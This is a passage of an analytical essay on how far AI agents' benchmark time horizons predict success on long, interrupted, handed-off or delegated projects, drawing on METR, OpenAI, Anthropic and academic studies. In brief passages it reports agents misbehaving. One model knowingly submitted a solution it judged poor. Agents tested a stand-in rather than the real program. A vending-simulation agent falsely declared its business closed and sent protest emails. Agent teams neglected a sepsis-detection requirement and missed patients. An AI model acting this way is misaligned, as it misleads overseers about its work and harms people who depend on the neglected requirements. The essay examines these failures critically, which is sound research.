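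Orlanski and colleagues report that agents' code eroded five times as fast per step as human code. This figure probably exaggerates the difference, because each agent step added a whole new set of features, while a step in a human project was a saved change, which may be only a few lines. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of resets from other causes, because no agent kept its earlier conversation and later stages may be harder. The models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier.

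The results still show how design choices affect later work, which a time horizon doesn't measure. METR scores a task once, when the agent submits it, and nobody has to build on the code afterward. A design that passes the tests counts as a full success even if it would make later work twice as hard.

### Resets in METR's measurements

METR's attempts can include a context reset, since its scaffolds have simple ways to keep a long attempt within the context window. In November 2025, METR also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with a basic scaffold that compacts context automatically. This scaffold seemed to do worse than METR's main one, but METR had refined it much less and couldn't run the two on exactly the same tasks.

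Better tools for managing long work made little difference either. In a later comparison, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex against its own simpler scaffolds. Both coding tools prompt the model to keep a to-do list, and Claude Code can pass searches and planning to helper agents. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code outperformed METR's scaffold in 50.7% of the samples with Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex did so in 14.5% with GPT-5.

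A list can even hinder a model. In one attempt, Claude Opus 4.5 reached the last step of its four-step plan, realised that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR suspects that the model was reluctant to reopen items it had ticked off.

These models had horizons of a few hours, so they may rarely have needed notes to finish a task. The comparison can't show whether lists and progress files help with work that lasts a week.

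Because resets can occur in METR's attempts, time horizons already reflect some ability to continue after losing text. The bug hunt described earlier requires roughly that ability, since the engineer mainly has to remember which fixes have failed. But recovery is fairly easy in METR's tasks because the instructions are complete from the start. Nobody adds a requirement halfway through, so the mistake in the shop example can't happen. The reviewed change, with three months of comments and decisions, depends much more on knowledge that the files don't contain.

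Longer projects also involve more resets. Suppose each reset has a 5% chance, independent of the others, of losing information the project can't succeed without. A task with one reset would then succeed 95% as often as it would with none, a difference that could easily go unnoticed in METR's data. With ten resets the figure would be 60%, and with fifty, 8%. Extending METR's curve to a month of work assumes that its slope already accounts for these extra losses. This can't be checked from a time horizon, which pools attempts with and without resets.

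### Whether learning during use would remove the limit

Some people argue that time horizons exist mainly because models don't learn while they work. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and these normally stay fixed during a project, so everything the model finds out has to fit in its context window or its notes. People get better at a project over weeks and don't have to reread everything they know each morning. A model capable of continual learning, which means updating its weights as it works, would start each session retaining what it learned in earlier ones. On this view, continual learning could remove the limit on horizons altogether, and today's limits just reflect how poorly context windows and notes substitute for it.

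One reply is that larger context windows and good notes already let agents keep much of a project's state across sessions. A plain log quadrupled the number of passes in Singh's test, and Carlini's agents built a compiler even though they started afresh nearly 2,000 times. Companies could also give agents far more of the information their staff have, such as old discussions, meeting notes and design documents, and the agents wouldn't need any new kind of learning to use it.

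Both replacements have limits. Models recall less accurately as the context window fills, and in the *EdgeBench* comparison, the advantage of a million-token window over a smaller one didn't grow between the second hour and the twelfth. Notes can hold a rule about order numbers, but an experienced maintainer's skill at guessing where a fault lies is harder to write down and might be better stored in a model's weights.

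Even with continual learning, a model would still have to choose what to keep. Anthropic says that a model using its memory system has to decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next. The system has a step called "dreaming" that organises memory and corrects mistakes. A model that learned the wrong lesson from a project would be harder to correct than a progress file, because a person can read the file and delete a line.

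Forgetting also can't explain every failure. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, meaning it failed about one in five tasks that take a person that long. Many of those attempts probably fitted in one context window. Better memory alone also wouldn't have made models' designs for new evaluations useful in METR's November tests. Continual learning would probably lengthen horizons on work that depends on accumulated knowledge, but there is no good reason to expect it to make them unlimited.

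METR's present measure might barely reflect the change, because agents start each of its tasks as newcomers. An agent that learned a program over several weeks might become as quick as the program's maintainers at making small fixes, without any change in its time horizon on self-contained tasks.

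## Interruptions, handoffs and waiting periods

An agent with perfect memory could still ruin a project by missing a change in the requirements, leaving work that a colleague can't continue, or acting before a result it needs has arrived. METR's tasks hardly test for these failures, because a single agent gets complete instructions at the start and little changes afterward unless the agent changes it.

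### Interruptions

In an interruption, new information arrives while the agent is working, such as a reviewer's objection or a client's change of mind. The agent has to work out which finished parts the information affects and change only those. This is hardest when later work depends on something that is no longer true.

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested a mild version, in which the task stays the same but the user describes it bit by bit. They split 600 instructions for coding, maths, summarising and similar tasks into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per message. In one problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60. Another message adds that two melt every 15 minutes, which raises the time he needs from three hours to five.

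When 15 models received an instruction in pieces over several messages, they scored 39% lower on average than when they got it all at once. They kept 95% of their original score when the same pieces arrived together as a list, so splitting the instruction lost little information. When the pieces arrived separately, models tended to guess the missing details, answer too early and then stick with the wrong answer. Scores in their best runs fell by only 16%, but the gap between their best and worst runs on the same instruction more than doubled.

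Those models are long out of date. Tack, Laban and Neville (July 2026) repeated the idea with newer models and more disruptive interruptions in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*. Their simulated user also revised earlier details and switched to a related task partway through. They invented a conversation history leading up to each of a set of existing test problems. The last message always left the original problem to solve, so they could score the answer as usual.

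After six such changes, GPT-5.5's score on school maths fell from 99% to 80.5%. On real software problems, its score fell only from 86% to 80%, Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 86% to 84%, and DeepSeek V3.2's didn't change. The test had 50 software problems, so six points is three problems. Coding agents can reread their files after each message, which may be why their scores fell less. But the scores of three models, including the older GPT-5.1, fell to zero on the software problems. Tack and colleagues found that agents such as GPT-5.1 used up their 100 tool calls per message, mostly on searching the code.

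Switching tasks lowered scores more than revising a detail did. On maths, GPT-5.5 scored 97% after two revisions and 87.5% after two switches. A revision replaces one fact, whereas after a switch the agent has to decide which parts of the old conversation still apply.

Interruptions can also help. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) tested 12 models on 61 jobs that each involved extending an existing program. For instance, a user of a drawing program first asks for a menu that creates connected shapes, and later wants the connecting lines to follow when someone drags a shape. Agents received the requirements all at the start, in stages, or in stages with reports of anything that didn't work.

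| | All models | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at the start | 40.3% | 59.0% |
| In stages | 51.6% | 68.9% |
| In stages, with failure reports | 64.1% | 72.1% |

The results differ from those of Laban and colleagues partly because the user had in effect divided the project into stages that each made sense alone, so an agent could finish one without guessing at the rest. Agents also got a new round of work with each message, and because the messages left out anything that already worked, agents could tell what was still missing.

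Of the requirements that had passed and were tested again, 11.4% later failed. At that rate, in a project with 20 working features, about two would break as it grew. After agents received reports of failures, only 15.4% of failed stages passed in full within two rounds of correction. In three-quarters of the runs that ended in failure, the agent either hadn't tested the program the way a user would use it or had tested a stand-in.

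*Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) found more damage with six models, most of them weaker. Over eight rounds of changing requirements, the models broke working code in 40 to 73% of tasks, and later rounds rarely fixed it.

Feng and colleagues only added requirements. Withdrawing a requirement can be harder, because the agent may have to undo an action that has already taken effect, such as placing an order. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) included withdrawals in long web tasks and found that six strong models still had trouble with interruptions.

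The staged coding jobs resemble the reviewed change, with its three months of comments, more closely than a maths conversation does. They suggest that a METR-style test, which presents everything at once, could underestimate an agent that gets regular guidance or overestimate one whose early decisions a reviewer later overturns. None of these experiments timed people on the same interrupted work, so they can't show whether interruptions set agents back more than people.

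### What a handoff has to carry

*Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* describes a handoff as a transfer of both information and accountability. The new worker has to learn where the work stands and know that they are now responsible for finishing it.

KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, measured what happens when the information is missing. They stopped a coding agent at up to three points in each of 75 real software problems: after its first edit, after its first test result, and after its first edit following a failed test. A second agent then took over the same files. It got no further information, the first agent's complete log, a free-form summary, or a note with fixed headings for what had changed, what the tests had shown, what was still uncertain, what to check and what might need undoing.

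When Qwen, a small open model, took over from itself, it needed a median of 99 steps with the files alone, 55 with the structured note and 41 with the complete log. Its success rate changed much less, from 46% with the files alone to 51% with the note and 52% with the log. For a different successor, Devstral, the log raised success from 34% to 49%. Successors with only the files needed the most steps when they took over after a failed test, because the files don't show what the first agent had tested or why it had changed the code.

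The success rates make the handoffs look easier than they were. In 61 of the 181 cases, the first agent had already solved the problem, and the second only had to avoid breaking the solution. In the 110 ordinary unfinished cases, success never rose above 28%. The problems were also rated at four hours or less, so the second agent needed to be told far less history than it would midway through a month-long project.

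A model that takes over a task may fail even with a complete record of the earlier work. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) uses 739 artificial tasks in which one model takes over from another. In some, a customer has changed a delivery address, and the new model has to finish the order without changing the address again. Each task had 8 to 17 requirements, and the table shows how often GPT-5.4 met all of them.

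| What GPT-5.4 received | All requirements met |
|---|---|
| Summary in prose | 42.8% |
| The most recent messages | 44.7% |
| Structured record of facts, decisions and remaining work | 52.1% |
| Complete history | 57.9% |
| The correct current state | 85.3% |

GPT-5.4 did far better when it was given the correct current state than when it was given the complete history, even though the history contained everything it needed. Some of that gap is artificial, because the correct state included much of what the agent had to report. GPT-5.4 also met about 90% of the individual requirements in most conditions, so many of the failures were small. Agents repeated a step that the structured record clearly marked as done in only two of 114 continuations.

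A sufficient handoff should therefore include the current state, the decisions that still hold and the reasons for them, the approaches that failed, what the project is waiting for, and what to do if that goes wrong. In the earlier example of the shop's order system, a list of changed files would have left out the warehouse's rule.

### Improving handoffs between people

Hospitals have studied the same problem at shift changes. I-PASS is a routine for handing patients from one doctor to the next, named after its five parts: illness severity, patient summary, action list, situational awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver. In the last part, the incoming doctor repeats the essentials back so they can catch any misunderstanding while the outgoing doctor is still there. The successors in KC and Budathoki's experiment had no chance to ask questions.

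Starmer and colleagues introduced the I-PASS handoff routine in nine training programmes in the United States and Canada and published the results in 2014. Medical errors fell by 23% and preventable harm to patients by 30%, according to *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff*. The routine doesn't teach doctors medicine, so the study suggests that hospitals can reduce errors without making their doctors more skilled. But the study compared results before and after the change, so other improvements made at the same time could have contributed. A later article, *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital*, calls the result an association.

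Better handoffs don't always lead to better outcomes. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, checked 705 written handoffs for nine required elements. Eight of the nine were still markedly better after 18 months, but readmissions and several complications hadn't changed significantly. Perhaps few of those complications came from poor handoffs.

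Still, both studies measured handoffs separately from the ability of the people involved. KC and Budathoki did the same for agents by keeping the model and the files fixed and changing only the note. A time horizon can't measure handoffs, because METR's agents never take over someone else's unfinished work.

### Nobody's responsibility

Agents can pass on all the necessary information and still leave no one responsible for part of the work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, November 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight coders, all running the same Anthropic model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so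 the agents had to choose between the two requirements.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's, by 59 percentage points. That means they missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 sepsis patients in the test group. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and five points or less for two weaker models.

The manager had divided the program into eight modules, and the coders mostly worked on their own modules. They were less likely than a single agent to run the finished program on real patient data, and less likely to fix the program if they noticed that it missed patients. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from studies of bystanders who don't help in an emergency because others are present.

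To see how much this behaviour mattered, the researchers had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the whole program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. On average across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. Among runs that were alike in these three respects, the difference was only 4 points. The three behaviours therefore statistically account for 84% of the original gap, though this doesn't prove they caused it. The model reading the transcripts also had access to each run's result, which could have biased its findings, although it had to quote evidence for each one.

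Group chats and mutual reviews didn't reliably help. The best remedy was for the manager to write down what the whole system had to achieve and put one coder in charge of safety, with permission to change any file. With these changes, the sepsis teams did as well as single agents.

In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same remedy worked for most models, but diffusion of responsibility explained the gap less clearly. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, but the largest on the sepsis task. A model's results when working alone, or even in a team on another task, are therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies will behave. An earlier study, *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), found that teams did better than single agents on business goals,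 so a team can seem to be doing well while neglecting a requirement that no agent is responsible for.

A project divided among several workers could fail even if each one finishes its own part correctly, because some problems don't belong to any single part. This weakens the idea that agents with an 80-hour horizon could complete much longer projects by acting as managers and workers.

### Waiting

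A waiting period requires little work but several decisions. The agent has to start the outside process correctly, record what it expects and why, decide when to check, and find something useful to do in the meantime. When a result arrives, the agent has to tell whether it is the one it needs and resume the work. If nothing arrives, it has to decide when to send a reminder or try another way.

Most tests leave out interruptions, handoffs and waiting periods, because time effectively stands still while the model thinks. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) simulates a smartphone with email, a calendar, shopping and other apps. The clock keeps running, and messages arrive on their own. In one scenario, the agent asks colleagues who will order a cab, and must order one itself if nobody replies within three minutes. A program checks whether each action was correct and came at the right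 time.

OpenAI's GPT-5, set to think at length, completed 69% of the tasks that required only a long series of actions and none of the timed ones. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 58% and 8%, respectively. Much of the gap arose because the models were slow. When the clock stopped while they were thinking, GPT-5 completed 34% of the timed tasks and Claude 27%. These figures are more relevant to a project that lasts days, where a few minutes of thought seldom matter, but they are still only about half the scores on the untimed tasks. Both models date from 2025, so the gap may be much smaller now.

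Waiting also gets harder when an agent has several tasks to track. *AsyncTool* (2026) gave agents several tasks at once and delayed the replies from their tools, so that a good agent would work on one task while waiting for a reply on another. The delays clearly lowered performance.

Longer simulations test whether an agent can keep a business going. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had agents run a simulated vending machine, ordering stock, waiting for deliveries and refilling the machine. In the shortest run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which lasted about 18 simulated days, the agent mistakenly thought its orders had arrived and told an assistant to stock the products. Waiting for the delivery would have fixed the mistake, but the agent decided the business had failed, announced its closure, and protested by email when the simulation kept charging fees.

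Vending-Bench 2 extends this to a simulated year, and a version called Arena has several agents compete, each running one machine, according to *AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark of the same kind. *AutoVend* also notes that a final result, such as the money earned, explains little about why an agent did well or badly. An agent could time many orders badly and still make a profit for the year because its high prices made up for them.

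A simulated year is also much easier to get through than a real one. The clock can jump to the next event, so the agent skips a week's wait, which may add only a line to its record. During a real week, a server may restart, a password may expire, or the company may replace the model with a newer version. Simulated suppliers behave as the designers expected, but real ones may answer half the question or send the wrong part. Mistakes in a real project also have lasting consequences, whereas a researcher can restart a simulation. However, a test that took a real year would finish after the model was obsolete.

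### How much software can solve

One could argue that better scaffolds would solve these problems without better models. A timer can wake an agent, a queue can hold its messages, and a form can make it write a proper handoff. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026) presents a framework that lets existing models take in new events while reasoning, without further training. Tools have also improved handoffs in hospitals. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* cites a study in which an electronic form raised compliance with the handoff routine from 73% to 96% and halved communication errors.

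If an agent checked on the training run described earlier every ten minutes for five days and reread 20,000 tokens each time, it would use 14.4 million tokens, more than the roughly 8 million that METR allows for a whole attempt. With a program that wakes it when the run ends, the agent would use almost no tokens while waiting.

But if the run goes wrong in the first hour, that program will waste five days. Someone has to decide beforehand which signs of trouble justify waking the agent, and a fixed rule will miss some of them. In *Engagement Process* (2026), an assistant worked on a long task while urgent emails came in. Checking the inbox at regular intervals helped, but the assistant couldn't respond to an email until the next scheduled check.

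The experiments on handoffs and interruptions give a rough idea of how much a scaffold can help. When GPT-5.4 took over another agent's work, giving it the complete history instead of the latest messages raised its success rate by 13 points. Telling it the correct current state added another 27 points. A scaffold can easily supply the history, but it would need to understand the project to supply the current state. In one of Tack and colleagues' tests, on database queries, GPT-5.5 scored 80% without interruptions and 65% when the user switched tasks. A perfect reminder of everything the user currently wanted raised this only to 75%, and in practice a model would have to write that reminder.

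Froger and colleagues tried a scaffold that can use several tools at once, which saved time and tokens but didn't raise scores. The remedy for diffusion of responsibility didn't require a better model, but the researchers already knew that safety was the goal teams neglected. A manager on a new project has to work out which requirement the team is likely to neglect.

Better scaffolds, the software around a model, could probably prevent many failures caused by missed messages, lost records and badly timed checks. Deciding what a successor needs to know, or whether silence means something has gone wrong, depends on the model's judgement, which should improve as models become more capable. A project forecast has to consider both the scaffold and the model's judgement, since the same model could do well or badly on the same project depending on its scaffold.

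### Where agents have the advantage

Agents avoid some of these problems. An agent doesn't tire, so it could do the whole shift job without a handoff and save the time each new person spends catching up. It can also respond at three in the morning to a result that a person wouldn't see until nine.

An agent handing off a task can leave an exact log that its successor can read quickly. The logs in KC and Budathoki's experiment had a median length of about 87,000 characters, including the original instructions. A person would need about an hour to read that much ordinary prose, so a format that works between agents may be useless to a person who has to take over.

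While a project waits for a client to choose between two designs, two copies of an agent can develop one each, and the team can discard the design the client rejects. Doing this with people would usually cost too much. But copies of the same model also tend to make the same mistakes. The sepsis task had eight coders who could have noticed that the program was missing patients, but having eight usually didn't help, because each treated the problem as someone else's.

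## How agents perform on delegated work

Most of the evidence so far comes from tasks designed as tests. AI companies have also begun to publish how often agents finish work that employees give them. That work involves vague requests, unfamiliar code and changes of plan, which METR's tasks mostly leave out. The most detailed figures come from OpenAI, which reported on its own researchers in September and November 2026.

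### Success rates inside OpenAI

In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), OpenAI uses an AI agent to classify the tasks that researchers gave to coding agents. The agent also estimates how long a person would have needed for each task and looks for evidence of whether the work succeeded. OpenAI leaves out tasks with an uncertain outcome and doesn't plot results based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

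The November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, gives the share of tasks that agents completed on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The September figures also include successes that needed help. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention, such as a correction from the researcher. If that proportion held in March, agents finished more than 26% of these tasks when people could step in, compared with 13% without help, so the two reports' success rates can't be combined into one series.

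Data from Anthropic also suggest that models can complete much longer tasks with human help. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* describes an analysis of two million records of Claude's use from November 2025. When requests came through the API, which other software uses to call the model, success fell to 50% on tasks estimated to take a human 3.5 hours. In ordinary chats, Anthropic estimated that success would fall to 50% at about 19 hours. Anthropic attributes the difference to users, who can correct the model as they go. However, people may also bring different tasks to chats, and Claude itself judged from the transcripts whether it had succeeded.

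Agents' success at OpenAI also depended on the kind of work. The table combines three rates from OpenAI's summary with two from the Russian news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Kind of work | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
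| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

These tasks may differ in length as well as in kind, so the table doesn't rank them by difficulty alone. One experiment can easily need several of them. If an agent has to build an environment, launch a training run and monitor it, and its failures are independent, it will do all three without help about 8% of the time (0.29 × 0.35 × 0.79). Even if the failures overlap as much as possible, it can't do better than 29%. If a researcher builds the environment and launches the run, the agent can usually do the monitoring without help.

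The rate for monitoring is encouraging for jobs like the training run described earlier, but it is unclear whether the estimates of human time include the wait.

### A rough horizon from two points

OpenAI's figures allow a crude estimate of a time horizon for delegated work. On METR's logarithmic scale, the midpoint of the two-to-four-hour range is 2.8 hours, and the midpoint of the four-to-eight-hour range is 5.7 hours, one doubling higher.

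In March, the odds of success were 0.30 (23% against 77%) on 2.8-hour tasks and 0.15 on tasks twice as long, so doubling the task length halved the odds. At that rate, the odds reach 1, a 50% chance of success, about 1.74 doublings below 2.8 hours, which puts the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes. In October, the odds were 0.85 and 0.54, and the same calculation gives a horizon of about 2.2 hours. The horizon therefore grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling every five months.

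This illustration is much less reliable than METR's fits. A curve with two adjustable numbers can pass through any two points, so this fit doesn't test whether the curve's shape is right. OpenAI's percentages are also rounded to whole numbers, which alone would allow a horizon of 43 to 58 minutes in March and 2.1 to 2.3 hours in October, and a doubling time of four to six months.

Even so, the result is well below the benchmark figures. METR had measured a horizon of about 16 hours by May, seven times the October estimate for delegated work. Growth is also a little slower, as Kinniment and colleagues found a doubling time of 3.6 months. If both rates continued, the gap would nearly double each year.

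### Naam's comparison

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam finds a much larger gap. From the companies' data, he estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He calculates that estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

The benchmark horizons in this comparison are partly extrapolated. Naam uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. Among the models METR had tested, an increase of about five points on the index corresponded to a doubling of the 80% horizon, so the index can be used to make rough estimates for models METR hasn't tested. Multiplying back from Naam's figures gives horizons of about 8.8 hours for OpenAI and 6.2 hours for Google.

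He puts METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview at four hours. Using that figure instead of the extrapolated values would still leave 15-fold and 27-fold gaps. Converting the index to a horizon therefore isn't the main source of the discrepancy, although it roughly doubles the gap for OpenAI.

The choice of 80% matters at least as much. Extending the two-point fit gives an 80% horizon of 13 minutes in March and 16 in October. The October figure matches Naam's, but only after he adjusted his upward to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. Both estimates also extrapolate far below two hours, the length of the shortest tasks in the data. With rounding alone, the March value could be anywhere from 9 to 17 minutes and the October value from 12 to 21, so these two points can't establish whether the 80% horizon shrank, stayed the same or doubled.

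OpenAI's charts cover more task lengths than that, and Naam concludes from the slow growth they show since June that the gap is widening quickly. But in the two-point fit, the same agents' 50% horizon more than doubled between March and October. The 80% horizon can grow much more slowly than the 50% horizon if many failures have causes that better models don't remove.

Such failures would also explain part of the gap. Suppose 15% of requests are impossible for any agent, whatever their length, and the agent's success on the rest follows a curve as steep as GPT-5's in METR's data. The agent must then complete 94% of the possible requests to reach 80% overall. Compared with its horizons on the possible requests alone, its measured 80% horizon would be about a fifth as long, and its measured 50% horizon about two-thirds as long.

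In Anthropic's API data, Claude succeeded on about 60% of requests that would take a person less than an hour and about 45% of those that would take over five hours. If the shorter tasks typically took half an hour, a logistic curve through 60% at that length and 50% at 3.5 hours would put the 80% horizon at 16 seconds, which is absurd as a measure of what the model could do. But the 50% horizon of 3.5 hours was longer than METR's figure of just under two hours for Claude Sonnet 4.5. So real work doesn't always give a shorter horizon than a benchmark, and the result depends heavily on who judges success and which success rate defines the horizon.

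Naam's essay has had little detailed criticism. Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, uses Naam's main chart to answer a critic who had cited METR's trend as evidence for very short timelines, but he doesn't test the calculation. Naam's comparison gives good reason not to treat benchmark horizons as workplace horizons, but its exact ratios are much less certain.

### Whose hours

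METR's task times come from capable newcomers. OpenAI's September report defines human task time only as the time "a human" would need, which could mean someone who already knows the code. Naam accepts that experts may be up to ten times as fast as METR's baseliners, but points out that his gaps are larger than that. Dividing them by ten would leave gaps of about threefold and fourfold.

The correction is probably proportionally larger for short tasks. On small fixes to METR's own code, newcomers needed roughly an hour to an hour and a half more than maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates assume an insider, a task estimated at 16 minutes would take a METR baseliner 80 to 110 minutes, and the 33-fold gap would shrink to between fivefold and sevenfold. At 50% success, the same extra time would turn 2.2 hours into about three and a half, a much smaller proportional change. If the classifier already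 estimates a newcomer's time, the correction does not apply.

Epoch AI studied OpenAI's Codex, a coding tool with public source code. It used three AI models to estimate how long one experienced engineer, working alone without AI, would need to reproduce each accepted change to the code. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor's changes were estimated to require more than 24 hours of that engineer's work.

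That is good evidence that people using agents can produce several days' work in one day. It can't give a time horizon, because it includes only accepted changes and a contributor may have made several in a day. Reproducing a finished change is also faster than working out what to change, so the estimates may leave out much of the original work.

### Who asks, and for what

A workplace success rate depends on the person giving the task as well as the agent. An employee may leave out a requirement, ask for something impossible, or know exactly where the agent is likely to go wrong. *Who the Agent Rewards* cites an Anthropic study from June 2026, covering about 235,000 people, in which coding sessions had a verified success rate of 15% for novices and 28 to 33% for users with at least intermediate expertise. Experts may also attempt different tasks, so their instructions may not account for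 the whole difference.

It also depends on which tasks people choose to hand over. OpenAI warns that changes in that choice may explain part of the rise since March, and some evidence supports this. In the September report, the use of agents for technical help and for monitoring runs had grown notably since January, and these two kinds of work have the highest success rates in the table above. Agents' total running time also increased elevenfold, to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026).

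A change in the mix of tasks could have a large effect on the success rate. If agents at first wrote only serving code, succeeding 25% of the time, and monitoring then grew to 39% of their tasks, their overall success rate would rise to 46% without any improvement in the model. This example is deliberately extreme, and the real shift was presumably smaller.

Changes in which tasks researchers delegate can also hide progress. OpenAI found that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer work over time. If they replace easy three-hour tasks with hard ones, the success rate for three-hour tasks can stay flat even as the agents improve. We can't separate the two effects using the published figures, so the five-month doubling time reflects both the agents' abilities and the tasks people gave them.

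### What counts as success

Leaving out uncertain outcomes could push the success rates either way. Suppose OpenAI's classifier couldn't determine the result of a third of the tasks, and agents succeeded on 46% of the rest. The true rate could be anywhere from 31%, if all the uncertain tasks failed, to 64%, if they all succeeded. Some researchers probably take a good result and leave without comment, so some successes may be excluded. But work whose result is hard to check tends to require judgement, and models did worst on that kind of work in METR's November tests. I expect the exclusion makes the agents' success rate look too high, but we can't tell from OpenAI's data.

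Classifiers that read transcripts can be quite reliable about simpler questions. When Anthropic compared its classifier with automatic records, more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code did contain code changes. It is much harder to tell from a transcript whether the code was any good. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work which seems finished can contain mistakes that people at OpenAI then have to spend a long time correcting.

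Benchmark scores can overstate how often an agent's work is acceptable. In METR's study of open-source changes, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code that passed the tests. At that rate, an agent that passes the tests on 80% of tasks would produce acceptable work on only about 40% of them. A company that counted only acceptable work would measure a much shorter 80% horizon for the same agent on the same tasks.

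Epoch AI applied a stricter standard in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). It gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. The models still did much of each job, with GPT-6.2 Astra scoring 65% on average and Claude Fable 5.2 scoring 82%.

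The two models also have similar scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Naam's conversion would therefore give them about the same time horizon, even though one did Epoch AI's work much better than the other.

### Work that Claude leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

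The index uses a six-level scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level called "leads", one below full autonomy, AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. At the level below that, AI does large parts of the work under close direction. These two levels together covered more than 90% of the work, and no measured part was fully autonomous.

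Anthropic built the index from internal documents such as Slack messages. It weights tasks by human working time, and some of the ratings come from Claude.

Anthropic's 26% figure is the share of the company's work that is of a kind Claude can mostly do under supervision. OpenAI measures how often an agent finishes a task that someone gave it, so every failure lowers the result. An agent could lead a quarter of the work and still fail often, or succeed nearly always on a narrow set of tasks, so the 26% share is not a success rate. The jump from 1% to 26% may also exaggerate the speed of progress, because a task counts in full as soon as it crosses from one level to the next.

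The measure fits what people at Anthropic told METR during its visit this autumn. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that they said research was advancing mainly with AI's help and less through fully autonomous contributions, though there were signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

Google reached a similar conclusion about its own work. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, and found that some components are becoming automated while people remain involved. The nine-minute figure in Naam's comparison comes from a chart Google published when it released Argon. The chart covers only one period, so it can't show how fast Google's agents are improving.

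### Tasks that take a few days

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and graded the result.

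The definition is also easy to meet, because it requires only that the system can do some tasks of this length and states no success rate. The claim is quite believable, given that Sumner's agents ported Bun in 11 days under his supervision. But the success rates OpenAI published with it only cover tasks of up to eight hours, so they provide no direct evidence of how often an agent completes three days of work.

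Extending the October fit gives some idea of how often agents would succeed without help. For three eight-hour days of work, or 24 hours, the logistic curve gives a success rate of 17%. The Weibull curve, which Hamilton fitted to METR's data, gives 14% if it passes through the same two points. For a month of work, the logistic curve gives 5% and the Weibull curve 1%. The curves match perfectly on the tasks OpenAI measured, but their fivefold difference at a month is a good reason not to use either for a forecast of that length.

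Human direction could greatly raise an agent's success rate on a three-day task, as it did on tasks of four to eight hours. A researcher who checks in each morning remembers why the team rejected an approach on the first day, notices that a colleague never replied, and tells the agent when the goal has changed. The agent might then finish the three-day task as a series of much shorter ones, without having to keep track of the whole project itself.

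## Which further measurements are needed

When a researcher keeps track of a project for an agent, nobody can tell how well the agent would have done so alone. METR's tasks seldom require agents to keep track of a project, so they don't measure this ability either. Anyone forecasting an agent's success on a week-long project therefore has to combine a measured time horizon with a guess about how much resets, handoffs and waits lower the chance of success. Measuring that effect requires an experiment that changes only those three things.

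### What researchers have proposed

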